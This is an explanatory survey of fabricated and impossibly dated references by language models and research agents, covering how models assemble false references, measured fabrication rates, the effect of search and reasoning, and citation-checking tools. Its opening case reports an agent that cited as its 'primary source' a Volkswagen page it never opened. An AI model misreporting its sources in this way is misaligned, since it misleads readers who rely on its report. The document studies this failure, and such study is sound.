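# Fabricated and Impossibly Dated Citations as a Test of Honesty in AI Research Agents

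## What a reference claims and the ways it can be false

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. People produced such references through careless copying and faulty memory before computers could write prose. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) examines one nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar and finds citing articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, though the journals are so poor that the dates are doubtful. Language models have since made fabrication much easier, and their false references have reached court filings, government reports and leading scientific conferences. Deloitte Australia refunded 98,000 Australian dollars over fabricated citations in a government report (Ansari, 2026, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*). False references also appear in the work of research agents, systems in which a language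 model plans an investigation, searches for sources, reads them and writes a report. These references damage the literature, and they may also be evidence about whether the system that wrote them is honest.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agents on 100 research tasks and kept a complete record of all 800 runs. In one run, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M3 compared different agencies' environmental and social scores for the same company. Its report listed six ratings for Volkswagen, including a B from MSCI and a 72 from EcoVadis, and cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source". The page's address ended in esg-ratings-159, and the record contains no attempt to open it. The agent had tried two similar Volkswagen addresses, one 15 times and the other 10, without success. Volkswagen mattered to the result because its ratings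 disagreed more than those of any other company in the data.

This could be a slip or a lie. The cited address looks like a splice of the two that failed, which ended in ratings-159 and esg-ratings-19353, and a tired person might make the same mistake. Or a page of search results might have shown both the address and the ratings, so the agent never needed to open anything. Or the agent may have had no source, in some sense registered that, and supplied an address that would look right. Fei and colleagues trace the numbers to either search results or the model's memory, and they do not establish whether the page exists. The record shows only that the agent never opened the page it called its primary source.

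### Models, agents and their records

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Nothing in this procedure requires the output to be true. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination if it is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The term implies nothing about intent. References are easy to get wrong because they consist of exact details, such as names, years and page numbers, and a plausible guess at these is seldom correct.

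A model's training text stops at a date called the training cut-off. The model cannot have learned about later papers in training, so if it cites one correctly, the details probably came from a tool or the user. Models can also be wrong about the current date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gives the example of Google's Nano Banana, which treated December 2024 as being in the future although its documented cut-off was June 2025.

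*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes research agents as systems that search the literature, plan work in several steps, use tools and write scientific reports. A tool might be a search engine, a page reader or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the tool log records both. Fei and colleagues' 800 runs contain about 73,000 such requests. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act or answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the developer keeps the chain of thought, it can be used as evidence alongside the log, but it is harder to interpret.

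### Four assertions in one line

A writer who puts a reference after a sentence in a research report ordinarily claims that the work exists, that the reference gives its details correctly, that the work supports the sentence, and that the writer has consulted it.

Much of a citation's usefulness depends on the first three. According to Ansari, citations supply evidence, let readers trace findings back to data and methods, and give credit. A citation to an invented work does none of these. A citation with the wrong author list credits the wrong people, but readers can still find the evidence.

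Custom has weakened the fourth assertion among human scholars. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated in 2003 that only about 20 per cent of citers read the original, a figure that Tay repeats. *Theory of citing* (2011) models scientists who copy some of their references from recent papers, and notes that the spread of misprints from one reference list to the next suggests that they copy without reading. A stricter standard suits an agent's report, because its reader has delegated the searching and reading and, without the log, has little except the references to show that the agent read anything. In the Volkswagen case, the words "primary source" make the assertion explicit.

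### Identifiers and databases

Two kinds of code make references easier to check. A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a unique code that a publisher or repository assigns to a work. arXiv is a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It gives each paper a number whose first four digits encode the year and month of submission. A paper whose number starts with 2607 was therefore submitted in July 2026, even if the reference gives a different year.

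Publishers register DOIs with Crossref, which holds records of authors, titles, venues and dates for more than 150 million works. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are free indexes that gather such records from many sources and link papers to the works they cite.

A working DOI does not guarantee that a reference is correct. *The fake citation landscape*, by Morley of the citation-checking company Grounded AI, gives examples from published papers. One article cites a study of thyroid nodules that does not seem to exist, with a DOI that leads to a different article. Another cites a real clinical trial on tooth sensitivity after bleaching but gives an invalid DOI.

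### Five kinds of failure

The mildest kind of false reference has a metadata error, meaning that it cites a real work but gets a detail wrong. Ansari found a NeurIPS paper that cited MuSR, a test of reasoning in language models, but omitted two of its authors, listed someone who wasn't an author, and gave the wrong conference and year. Agents make the same mistake. OpenAI's Deep Research credited a paper on database queries to "Kulkarni et al. (2025)", although none of its authors is named Kulkarni. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, suspect that the model's training data included a different paper by Kulkarni on the same subject.

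A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe one in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*: Schleider, Abel and Weisz, "Single-session interventions for mental health", *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022. The first author has published on single-session treatment for teenagers, and the other two have written with that author. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers are plausible for that volume. The DOI begins like the journal's genuine ones but does not resolve. Models with search tools can also fabricate references. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a search engine and a page reader, and it still cited a nonexistent ResearchGate page for a claim about counting bus passengers.

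A reference can be called fabricated whether or not the writer meant to deceive. Ansari classified 100 fabricated references in NeurIPS papers but could not determine whether they resulted from fraud, negligence or honest mistakes.

These two failures can be hard to tell apart. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected a hallucination. The journal later corrected the reference to point to his preprint, and one of the paper's authors called the original a corrupted suggestion from a language model. A workable test is whether a reader can still tell which work the writer meant, and by that test this was a badly damaged reference to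 a real paper.

Studies define hallucinated citations differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates papers that do not exist from real papers with corrupted details. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counts substantial mismatches in the author list as hallucinations, but not wrong years or venues. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation-checking tools, labels real references with only the publication year changed as "hallucinated".

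Studies differ widely on how many suspect references are wholly invented. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) took the references its matching program could not confirm and sorted them by how closely they resembled indexed works. It found that 58.3 per cent were probably real papers that narrowly missed the matching threshold, 31 per cent were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6 per cent resembled no indexed work. Ansari, by contrast, classed 66 of 100 as total inventions. Much of the gap probably arises because human checkers had already removed the likely genuine references from Ansari's sample.

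An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not support the sentence. One of Fei and colleagues' agents made a claim about the minerals at the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle, but cited a study that explains the same seismic measurements by temperature. Sometimes only part of a sentence is unsupported. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reproduces an agent's sentence on what Japanese consumers will pay for safer food, with a link to a survey; two parts of the sentence had no support in the material the agent was working from. Database lookups don't catch unsupported citations because they don't check whether the work supports the sentence. As Tay writes in a later article on academic search tools, "a verified citation proves a paper exists".

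A stale link is a web address that once worked but no longer does, for instance because a journal's new owner rearranged the site. A reader who clicks on it may get the same "404, not found" message as from an invented address. A database can also supply an address that was wrong from the start. Tay found a dead link in a reference from Undermind, a search tool for scholarly papers, and attributed it to an existing error in the source record.

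A temporally impossible reference has dates that cannot all be true. The clearest example is a work that first became public after the text that cites it. Such a reference is also a metadata error if the writer mistyped the year of a real paper, or a fabrication if a model invented the paper and dated it next year.

A citation can have an impossible date even when the cited work is real and correctly dated, because the false date may belong to the text that cites it. PaperCheck's *The Paper That Was "Published" Before It Existed* describes a plagiarised copy that was falsely dated before the original but cited sources from a year after its own supposed publication. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells checking software.

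A paper can also innocently cite a work with a later date than its own. *Citing is earlier than Cited?* (2020) identifies three such papers and suggests that the researchers may have known one another or talked at a conference. *Biblioranking fundamental physics* (2018) reports a small number of these "acausal" citations in the physics database InSpire.

Research agents can also cite papers published after the date their task allows. Li and colleagues built their tasks from published surveys and told the agents to use only papers from before a given date, the as-of date. Some models ignored the limit and retrieved the survey from which their task was built. That survey exists and might support every sentence in the report. An agent that cites it breaks an instruction, but the reference is possible because the agent worked after the survey came out. The reference becomes impossible only if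 the report presents itself as written on the as-of date.

### Why references suit a test of honesty

Most statements in a research report are hard to check. An expert may need hours to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and two experts may disagree. Russinovich and colleagues call citations "a more auditable surface", and in one large scan their software checked them for about four US cents per paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes the same case for web addresses, since an outsider can verify whether one exists.

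Unlike human authors, agents can leave a full record of what they opened, so an investigator can use the tool log to check the claim that the writer consulted the source. A false claim of this kind bears more directly on honesty than an error about chemistry would, because it concerns the agent's own recent actions. It is harder to establish whether those actions were still in the model's context when it wrote the reference.

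Cheap checks make mistakes. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, searched six databases, Crossref and OpenAlex among them, and still looked by hand for every reference that the software failed to find. Three measures describe how well a check performs:

- Precision is the share of flagged references that really are fabricated.
- Recall is the share of fabricated references that the check flags.
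- The false-positive rate is the share of genuine references that the check wrongly flags.

Suppose that 10 references in 1,000 are fabricated, and that a check flags 9 of them along with 20 genuine ones. The check has 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of only 2 per cent, but because fabrication is rare, its precision is 31 per cent. More than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

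Audits also flag references that were not fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, found 30 hallucinated references, but most of the suspicious ones were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) attributed 737 of 939 apparently nonexistent references to software that had garbled the text of real references while extracting it from PDFs. Naddaf and Quill's team checked by hand the 100 publications that a commercial tool had ranked most suspicious. They confirmed that 65 publications contained at least one invalid reference and found that the references in another 22 pointed to genuine publications. They could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

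## How often models invent references, and why

A language model that cannot search has to write references from what it retained in training. In tests of such models, from about a tenth to nearly all of the references matched no real work. Giving a model a search engine removes most of these invented references but introduces some other errors.

### Composing a reference from fragments

Suppose a user asks a model for a paper on the seismic retrofit of masonry buildings. The model writes the reference one piece at a time, basing each piece on the request and on what it has already written. It might start with a surname that often appears near this subject in its training text. It then adds a title that fits the subject and resembles others in the field, a journal that publishes such work, a likely year, and a DOI that begins the way that journal's DOIs do. If one particular paper appeared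 often enough in the training text, all these pieces match that paper and the reference is correct. Otherwise, each piece can be plausible even though the full reference matches no real paper. A model that answers directly cannot go back and correct an early mistake, so the later pieces build on it.

The fragments can also come from the prompt. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) included example papers in its prompts. Every reference that xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave for the field of artificial intelligence was invalid, and most combined pieces of those examples.

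Because a model assembles a reference from parts, a wrong reference is often partly right. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal was correct 97 per cent of the time and the year 96 per cent, but the author list only 52 per cent. When the list was wrong, the model had typically got the first author right and invented the others. Other answers paired a real title with the wrong identifier, such as the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

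Models might instead be repeating false references from their training text. Tay doubts this, since such references make up a tiny fraction of that text. The results of Topaz and colleagues support Tay's doubt. Fifty of their passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The models' answers seldom resembled it, and when they did fabricate a reference, they generally made up a new one.

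To find which parts of a reference models get wrong most often, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models, mostly with 14 to 32 billion parameters, write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics. When the models listed 15 references at a time, none got the authors right in more than 14 per cent of references. Titles were correct in 11 to 40 per cent, depending on the model, and the best model got every field right in 8 per cent. The citation style made no measurable difference. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, which suggests that a model starts with the papers it recalls best and then begins making them up.

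Studies differ on which field of a reference is hardest for models to get right. In a test on 931 papers, summarised in *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch found that the DOI was consistently the worst field. In Chen and colleagues' test, though, one model got more DOIs right than titles.

### Why rarely mentioned works fail first

A model trains on a paper's details more often if many documents mention the paper. People outside the developer usually can't count those mentions, so researchers use citation counts instead. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the accuracy of the model's reference to it. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from assembling a plausible record to recalling a real one. Beyond about 1,200, it reproduced the record almost word for word, though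 volume and page numbers stayed unreliable. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) puts the threshold for almost word-for-word recall near 1,000 citations for GPT-4.1 in computer science. The required output format in that test gave the model no way to say it did not know.

The real papers that models cite are also mostly famous ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser found that the median confirmed reference had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in the same fields has 50 to 100. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, real papers recurred far more often than invented ones, and the most frequent included well-known works such as "U-Net" in computer vision. An invented reference has no stable record to draw on, so a second run usually produces a different one.

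How often a model invents references also depends on the topic, for the same reason. In a study that Naser recounts, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. It fabricated 6 per cent of those on major depression and 28 to 29 per cent of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

Recent papers have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28 per cent of the references dated 2000 were invalid, against 99 per cent of those dated 2025. The year is the one the model wrote, so the 2025 figure partly reflects a tendency to give invented papers recent dates and is not a failure rate for recalling real papers from that year. The models also came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training must have stopped before most of the 2025 papers appeared.

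### Why training leaves models guessing

Developers first train a model to predict a large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to be more useful and accurate (post-training). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements and that post-training, as developers now run it, helps some of them persist.

The argument about pretraining uses the language model to classify statements as true or false, accepting those to which it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. If the model seldom wrote falsehoods, this classifier would seldom make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections that are usually small. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier can't reliably tell true statements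 from false ones unless the fact was in the training text.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often the model will face facts that never appeared there. A birdwatcher can reason in the same way. If 20 of 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a new species. For a model that has only been through pretraining, the result is a lower limit that holds with at least 99 per cent probability:

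error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. For birthdays, E is 364. If N is a billion and s is 20 per cent, the second and third terms together come to about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 19 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, and pretraining discourages poor calibration.

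References fit this argument less well than birthdays do. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), points out that even an uncited article tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes. Most references, except very recent ones, therefore appear more than once, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent them. The paper suggests limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store much else besides article titles. The citation thresholds support this suggestion, because models still get papers with 50 citations wrong, even though such papers have certainly appeared more than once.

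The argument about post-training is that common scoring methods reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of getting a reference right, and a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or for "I don't know". Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is one point, and the same guess loses 0.4 points on average. At 0.9, the penalty is nine points.

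Requests for references can create similar pressure. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and also to list at least eight. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic-style documents under looser and stricter citation requirements. Invalid or inconsistent references were more common under stricter requirements. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims about concepts. The sample is small, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that demanding references can change the kind of error a model makes without preventing errors.

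Models can learn to decline requests for references they cannot reliably supply. In the biomedical test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52 per cent of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Fabricated references made up 10 per cent of all its responses, the lowest share of the 26 models. Yet when it answered, 21 per cent of its references were fabricated, against 13 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. The comparison is rough because the two models may not have faced the same mix of passages. Still, the requests Opus 4.8 declined were evidently not exactly the ones it would have got wrong.

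### Looking for the error inside a model

Chen and colleagues also looked inside one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for signs of false references. The model processes text in 64 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take these numbers as input, to tell correct from incorrect details, with separate probes for authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random incorrect example above a random correct one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

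Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields, so a probe that could spot invented authors was nearly useless for invented titles. If the model has a general internal signal that a reference is false, these probes did not detect it. It is also unclear how much the successful probes reveal about the model's knowledge, because the author probe scored about 0.9 even in the early layers and may partly have picked up features of the names themselves, such as how common they are.

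Chen and colleagues next looked for individual neurons, the small computing units within a layer, whose activity predicted errors. Out of about 1.8 million, they selected between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles). They then multiplied the activity of these neurons by four, or silenced them, and had the model write new references. For comparison, they silenced random neurons. The table gives the percentage of references in which each field was correct. In the third and fourth columns, each row shows the effect of changing the neurons selected for that field.

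| Field | Model unchanged | Selected neurons × 4 | Selected neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every field, which Chen and colleagues regard as their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2 per cent, so at least some of the damage was general disruption. Silencing the neurons raised title and author accuracy by about six points each, barely changed DOI accuracy, and made years and venues slightly less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references. These results are some evidence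 that particular neurons contribute to false titles and author names in one model, but silencing them is far from a solution.

### Rates in controlled tests

Walters and Wilder ran an influential early test in 2023. According to Naser, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 resulting references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 per cent. Those models are long out of date, but they already fabricated references in a familiar way, often attaching real authors' names to nonexistent titles.

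In a much larger study, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, each from a different company, for references in 40 areas of computer science and obtained about 332,000 usable ones. Their software rejected a reference if it could find no work with a closely similar title. It rejected half of them overall, with rates ranging from 14 per cent for DeepSeek's V3.1 to 95 per cent for a small Tencent model called Hunyuan-A13B. A manual check of 400 rejected references confirmed that 392 were invalid. The average rejection rate across models ranged from 29 per cent in computational linguistics to 80 per cent in digital libraries.

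Naser collected 69,557 references from ten mostly smaller commercial models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. With prompts for recent advances, 74.1 per cent of references failed the check, compared with 55.0 per cent with prompts for influential or "seminal" papers. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points, which fits the explanation that models retain little about papers that few documents mention.

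Naser's failure rate over all 69,557 references is 42 per cent, which is lower than the rate for either kind of request, so the total must include something else. It may include a further condition, described in the appendix, in which the models chose five papers from a supplied list. If so, the published rates for individual models, from 11 to 57 per cent, understate how often the models fail when they work from memory. Naser also found that a title was real 96 per cent of the time if at least three models gave it, against 17 per cent if only one did. Including the list-based answers would inflate that result, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will naturally agree on real papers.

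The study also concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for them, because 3,030 responses to prompts without such a request contained none. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows that the models followed an instruction. It does not show what they would do if the prompt did not mention references.

Topaz and colleagues tested newer models, released up to May 2026. Over about 24,500 responses, the models fabricated 55 per cent of their references, from 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98 per cent for Ministral 3B, a very small model from Mistral. Together, the five models from 2026 fabricated 35 per cent of their references and got every field right in 32 per cent of responses. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of complete accuracy, at only 55 per cent.

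### GPT-5.5 with less and more reasoning

Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, tested whether this setting affects the references a model gives. They chose 1,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in highly ranked journals. Between July and September 2026, they gave GPT-5.5 each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract and asked for 20 relevant references, once at low effort and once at high effort. The model had no search tool.

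Software then looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. It counted a reference as verified if it found a record with a nearly identical title, sufficiently similar authors and the same surname for the first author. A looser match counted as possible, and anything else as unresolved. At low effort, 78.3 per cent of references were verified, 9.4 per cent possible and 12.4 per cent unresolved. At high effort, the figures were 84.8, 8.5 and 6.8 per cent. The verified share rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points per paper (95 per cent confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3), and it rose in every group of research fields.

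An unresolved reference may still be real. The databases may lack a record of the work, especially if it is a book or a paper in a minor journal. The model may have reworded a real title so much that the software missed it. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted the details of each reference before the search and could have made mistakes. Mobini and colleagues say that failing to find a match does not prove that a publication doesn't exist. Nobody checked the unresolved references by hand, so the rate of fabrication is unknown. At low effort, it could be well below 12.4 per cent.

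A verified reference can still contain errors, because verification did not include checking the year or the DOI. On a separate measure of accuracy, 61 per cent of references had correct details at low effort and 72 per cent at high effort.

It is unclear why more reasoning helps. The model might be rejecting doubtful references, or it might be choosing more famous papers, which it recalls better and which the databases are more likely to contain. The low-effort and high-effort lists for each paper differed considerably. Only about a third of the low-effort references were both verified and present in the high-effort list.

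GPT-5.5's summaries of its own reasoning do not resolve the question. At high effort, they mentioned uncertainty and checking more often. Within each setting, however, papers whose reasoning summaries mentioned checking more often did not consistently have more verified references. Difficult papers may prompt more caution and also produce more errors, which would hide any real benefit of checking. One high-effort summary reads "I'll verify the titles and page numbers for accurate citations", but the model had no way to look them up and could at most compare one recollection with another.

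### Why the rates differ so widely

Some of the variation comes from the models. In every family that Topaz and colleagues tested in more than one size, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references. Newer models are often better, but not always. Naser found that the rate of invented references fell from 45 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11 per cent with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57 per cent with Haiku 4.5. Training a model to reason does not guarantee an improvement either. Chen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got 2.9 per cent of references fully correct, while a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 got only 0.4 per cent.

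The task can matter as much as the model. GPT-5 failed on 51 per cent of the references in Xu and colleagues' test, while the smaller GPT-5-mini failed on 11 per cent in Naser's, although a larger model would normally do better. Xu and colleagues covered obscure areas of computer science and asked for long lists, whereas Naser used well-known subjects and probably counted answers that models chose from a list. The biomedical test may have been unusually hard because 50 of its 69 passages originally cited an invented reference, and no real paper may fit some of them.

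Much of the rest comes from differences in how studies define an invented reference. Naser scored each match out of 100 and rejected anything below 80. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate from 57 to 23 per cent and moves GPT-5-nano from second place to fifth. Including refusals in the total also halves the measured rate for a model that declines half the requests.

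Similar tests of the same model can produce similar results. GPT-5.5 gave a verifiable reference in 76 per cent of its biomedical responses, close to the 78 per cent that Mobini and colleagues found at low effort. None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026, and any rate soon goes out of date as new models replace old ones.

### What search changes

With a search tool, a model can copy a reference from a record instead of composing it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5.4 nano the same 651 questions with web search on, and compared the addresses it cited with those its searches returned. All 22,315 cited addresses were in the search results. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the share of citations that came from search results ranged from 89 to 100 per cent across ChatGPT models. The rest were not necessarily invented,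 since a model might also find an address on a page it opens.

Agents that write research papers show a similar improvement. *BizSage* (2026) reports no hallucinated references among 894 from its own agent, five from the rival InternAgent-1.5 and two from another rival, EvoScientist. Search had almost eliminated invented references, but about 40 per cent of InternAgent's valid ones came from unrelated fields.

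Some systems go further and never let the model write a reference. In the method Tay describes, the database attaches a unique code to each passage it returns, and the model puts only that code after a sentence. Ordinary software then confirms that the code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces the code with the stored reference. The model can't invent an author or a title, but it can still attach the wrong passage to a claim. The method suits a fixed collection of papers and is harder to apply to the open web.

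Xu and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. When they switched on online search and step-by-step reasoning together, they found no consistent benefit, and GPT-5's failure rate rose from 43 to 59 per cent. They reached the models through an intermediary service and could use only the settings it offered, which may differ from the search that the companies build into their own products. Because they made both changes at once, they also could not separate the effects of search and reasoning. The experiment mainly shows that turning on a search option does not ensure that a model finds the right records and copies them.

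An agent with a search tool can still make up part of a reference, as probably happened with the Volkswagen address. Other deep research agents also cite web addresses that have never existed. In such cases, the fragments come from search results instead of training. The risk is probably greatest when a page fails to load and the agent still needs a source for something it has already written.

An agent that copies references from an index will also copy the index's errors, such as a wrong year on a record that merges a preprint with the published version. Indexes can also contain works that do not exist. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works that are not online, but it also gives invented works an entry and a citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear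 to create such entries, but loose matching could still lead them to count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

Tay tried this with the nonexistent paper that has 43 citations. The free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, searched the web and replied that the paper was real. Its evidence was a journal's web page that cited the paper. The paid version sometimes found a social media post that said the reference was fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

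## Checking whether a cited work exists

An existence check searches bibliographic databases for a record that matches a reference. If it finds none, the work may be invented, the software may have misread the reference, or the databases may lack the work.

### From the printed reference to candidate records

Russinovich's documentation for the checking tool *RefChecker* includes a sample reference to a 2019 paper by Shuang Li and Yifan Chen, "Efficient Neural Network Pruning Using Iterative Sparse Retraining". The title looks ordinary, and pruning, which removes connections a neural network can do without, is a real research topic.

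The software first has to find the reference list, cut it into separate entries and split each entry into fields such as authors, title, venue, year and DOI. This is easy with BibTeX, a file format that labels every field, but much harder with a PDF. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn (2026) describe Hallucinator, a tool they built while chairing computer science conferences. Neither of the two existing PDF-reading programs they tried extracted references reliably, so they wrote their own rules for 20 citation formats. Even working out where the author list ended and the title began was difficult.

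Language models can do this job better than fixed rules. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, present a checker called CiteTracer. Rules alone extracted 85.6 per cent of author fields correctly, and having a model reread the text raised this to 98.2 per cent. But models also make mistakes of their own at this stage. Russinovich warns that GPT-4o may invent DOIs while extracting references, which would make a sound reference look false. Ordinary software can do similar damage. Of the 154 DOIs that İlter counted as broken, 29 had lost their endings during extraction from the PDF. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

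Next, the software looks up the DOI or arXiv number, if there is one, and searches several databases for the title. A title search nearly always returns something, because databases return the closest titles even when none matches, so the software has to decide whether any result is the cited work. For the pruning paper, suppose the closest result is "Learning both weights and connections for efficient neural networks", a real 2015 paper by Song Han, Jeff Pool, John Tran and William J. Dally.

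### A matching rule at work

Mobini and colleagues used the following rule in their test of GPT-5.5. Each candidate record gets a score:

C = 0.55T + 0.45A

T is the similarity of the titles. The software sorts the words of each title alphabetically and compares the resulting strings letter by letter. A is the similarity of the author lists, which the software compares as sets of words, ignoring order and tolerating extra names. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

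The three highest-scoring candidates go forward. The reference counts as verified if one of them has T of at least 0.90, A of at least 0.50 and the same first-author surname as the reference. It counts as possible if one has T above 0.80 and A above 0.40. Otherwise it is unresolved.

The table shows how the rule applies to a genuine reference, two garbled versions of it and the pruning paper. The genuine reference is to "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun.

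| Reference | T | A | C | Same first surname? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Verified |
| Garbled author: "Jian He" instead of Kaiming He | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Verified |
| Garbled title: "Networks" instead of "Learning" | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | Yes | Possible |
| Invented: the pruning paper, compared with Han's | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 | No | Unresolved |

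The reference to "Jian He" gets a perfect score because every word in its author list also appears in the true list, where "Jian" is Jian Sun's given name. Leaving out authors doesn't lower the score either, for the same reason, although *Testing Our Foundations* found that missing names were by far the most common author error in computing-education papers. The rule still gives the right result, because it checks only whether the cited paper exists, and this one does. Catching the wrong name requires a separate comparison of details.

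The invented paper scores well above zero because titles in the same field share words and unrelated names share letters. So the thresholds have to be high, which makes some genuine references fail. Stringhini and Blackburn found that some databases store only a paper's main title. "Neurological divide: An fMRI study of prose and code writing" is a real paper, but if a database listed it as "Neurological divide", a full and correct reference would get a title similarity of 0.49, slightly lower than the invented paper's.

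### Details, web searches and human judgement

RefChecker searches five databases and compares each reference with the records it finds. It flags a reference for closer inspection if no database confirms it, if its DOI or arXiv number belongs to another paper, or if its web address is broken or leads to something else. It also flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60 per cent of the names match. It does not flag a reference only because the year is off by one or the venue name is a variant.

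A language model then searches the web for each selected reference. It must find a page devoted to the work itself, since a mention in another paper's reference list doesn't count. This requirement guards against ChatGPT's mistake of accepting a nonexistent paper because a journal page cited it. If the model finds a source, RefChecker compares the reference with that source by its ordinary rules instead of relying on the model's opinion. The final verdict is that fabrication is likely, uncertain or unlikely. For the pruning paper the verdict was "likely", because the search found no trace of it and it was missing from the proceedings of ICML 2019, a machine learning conference.

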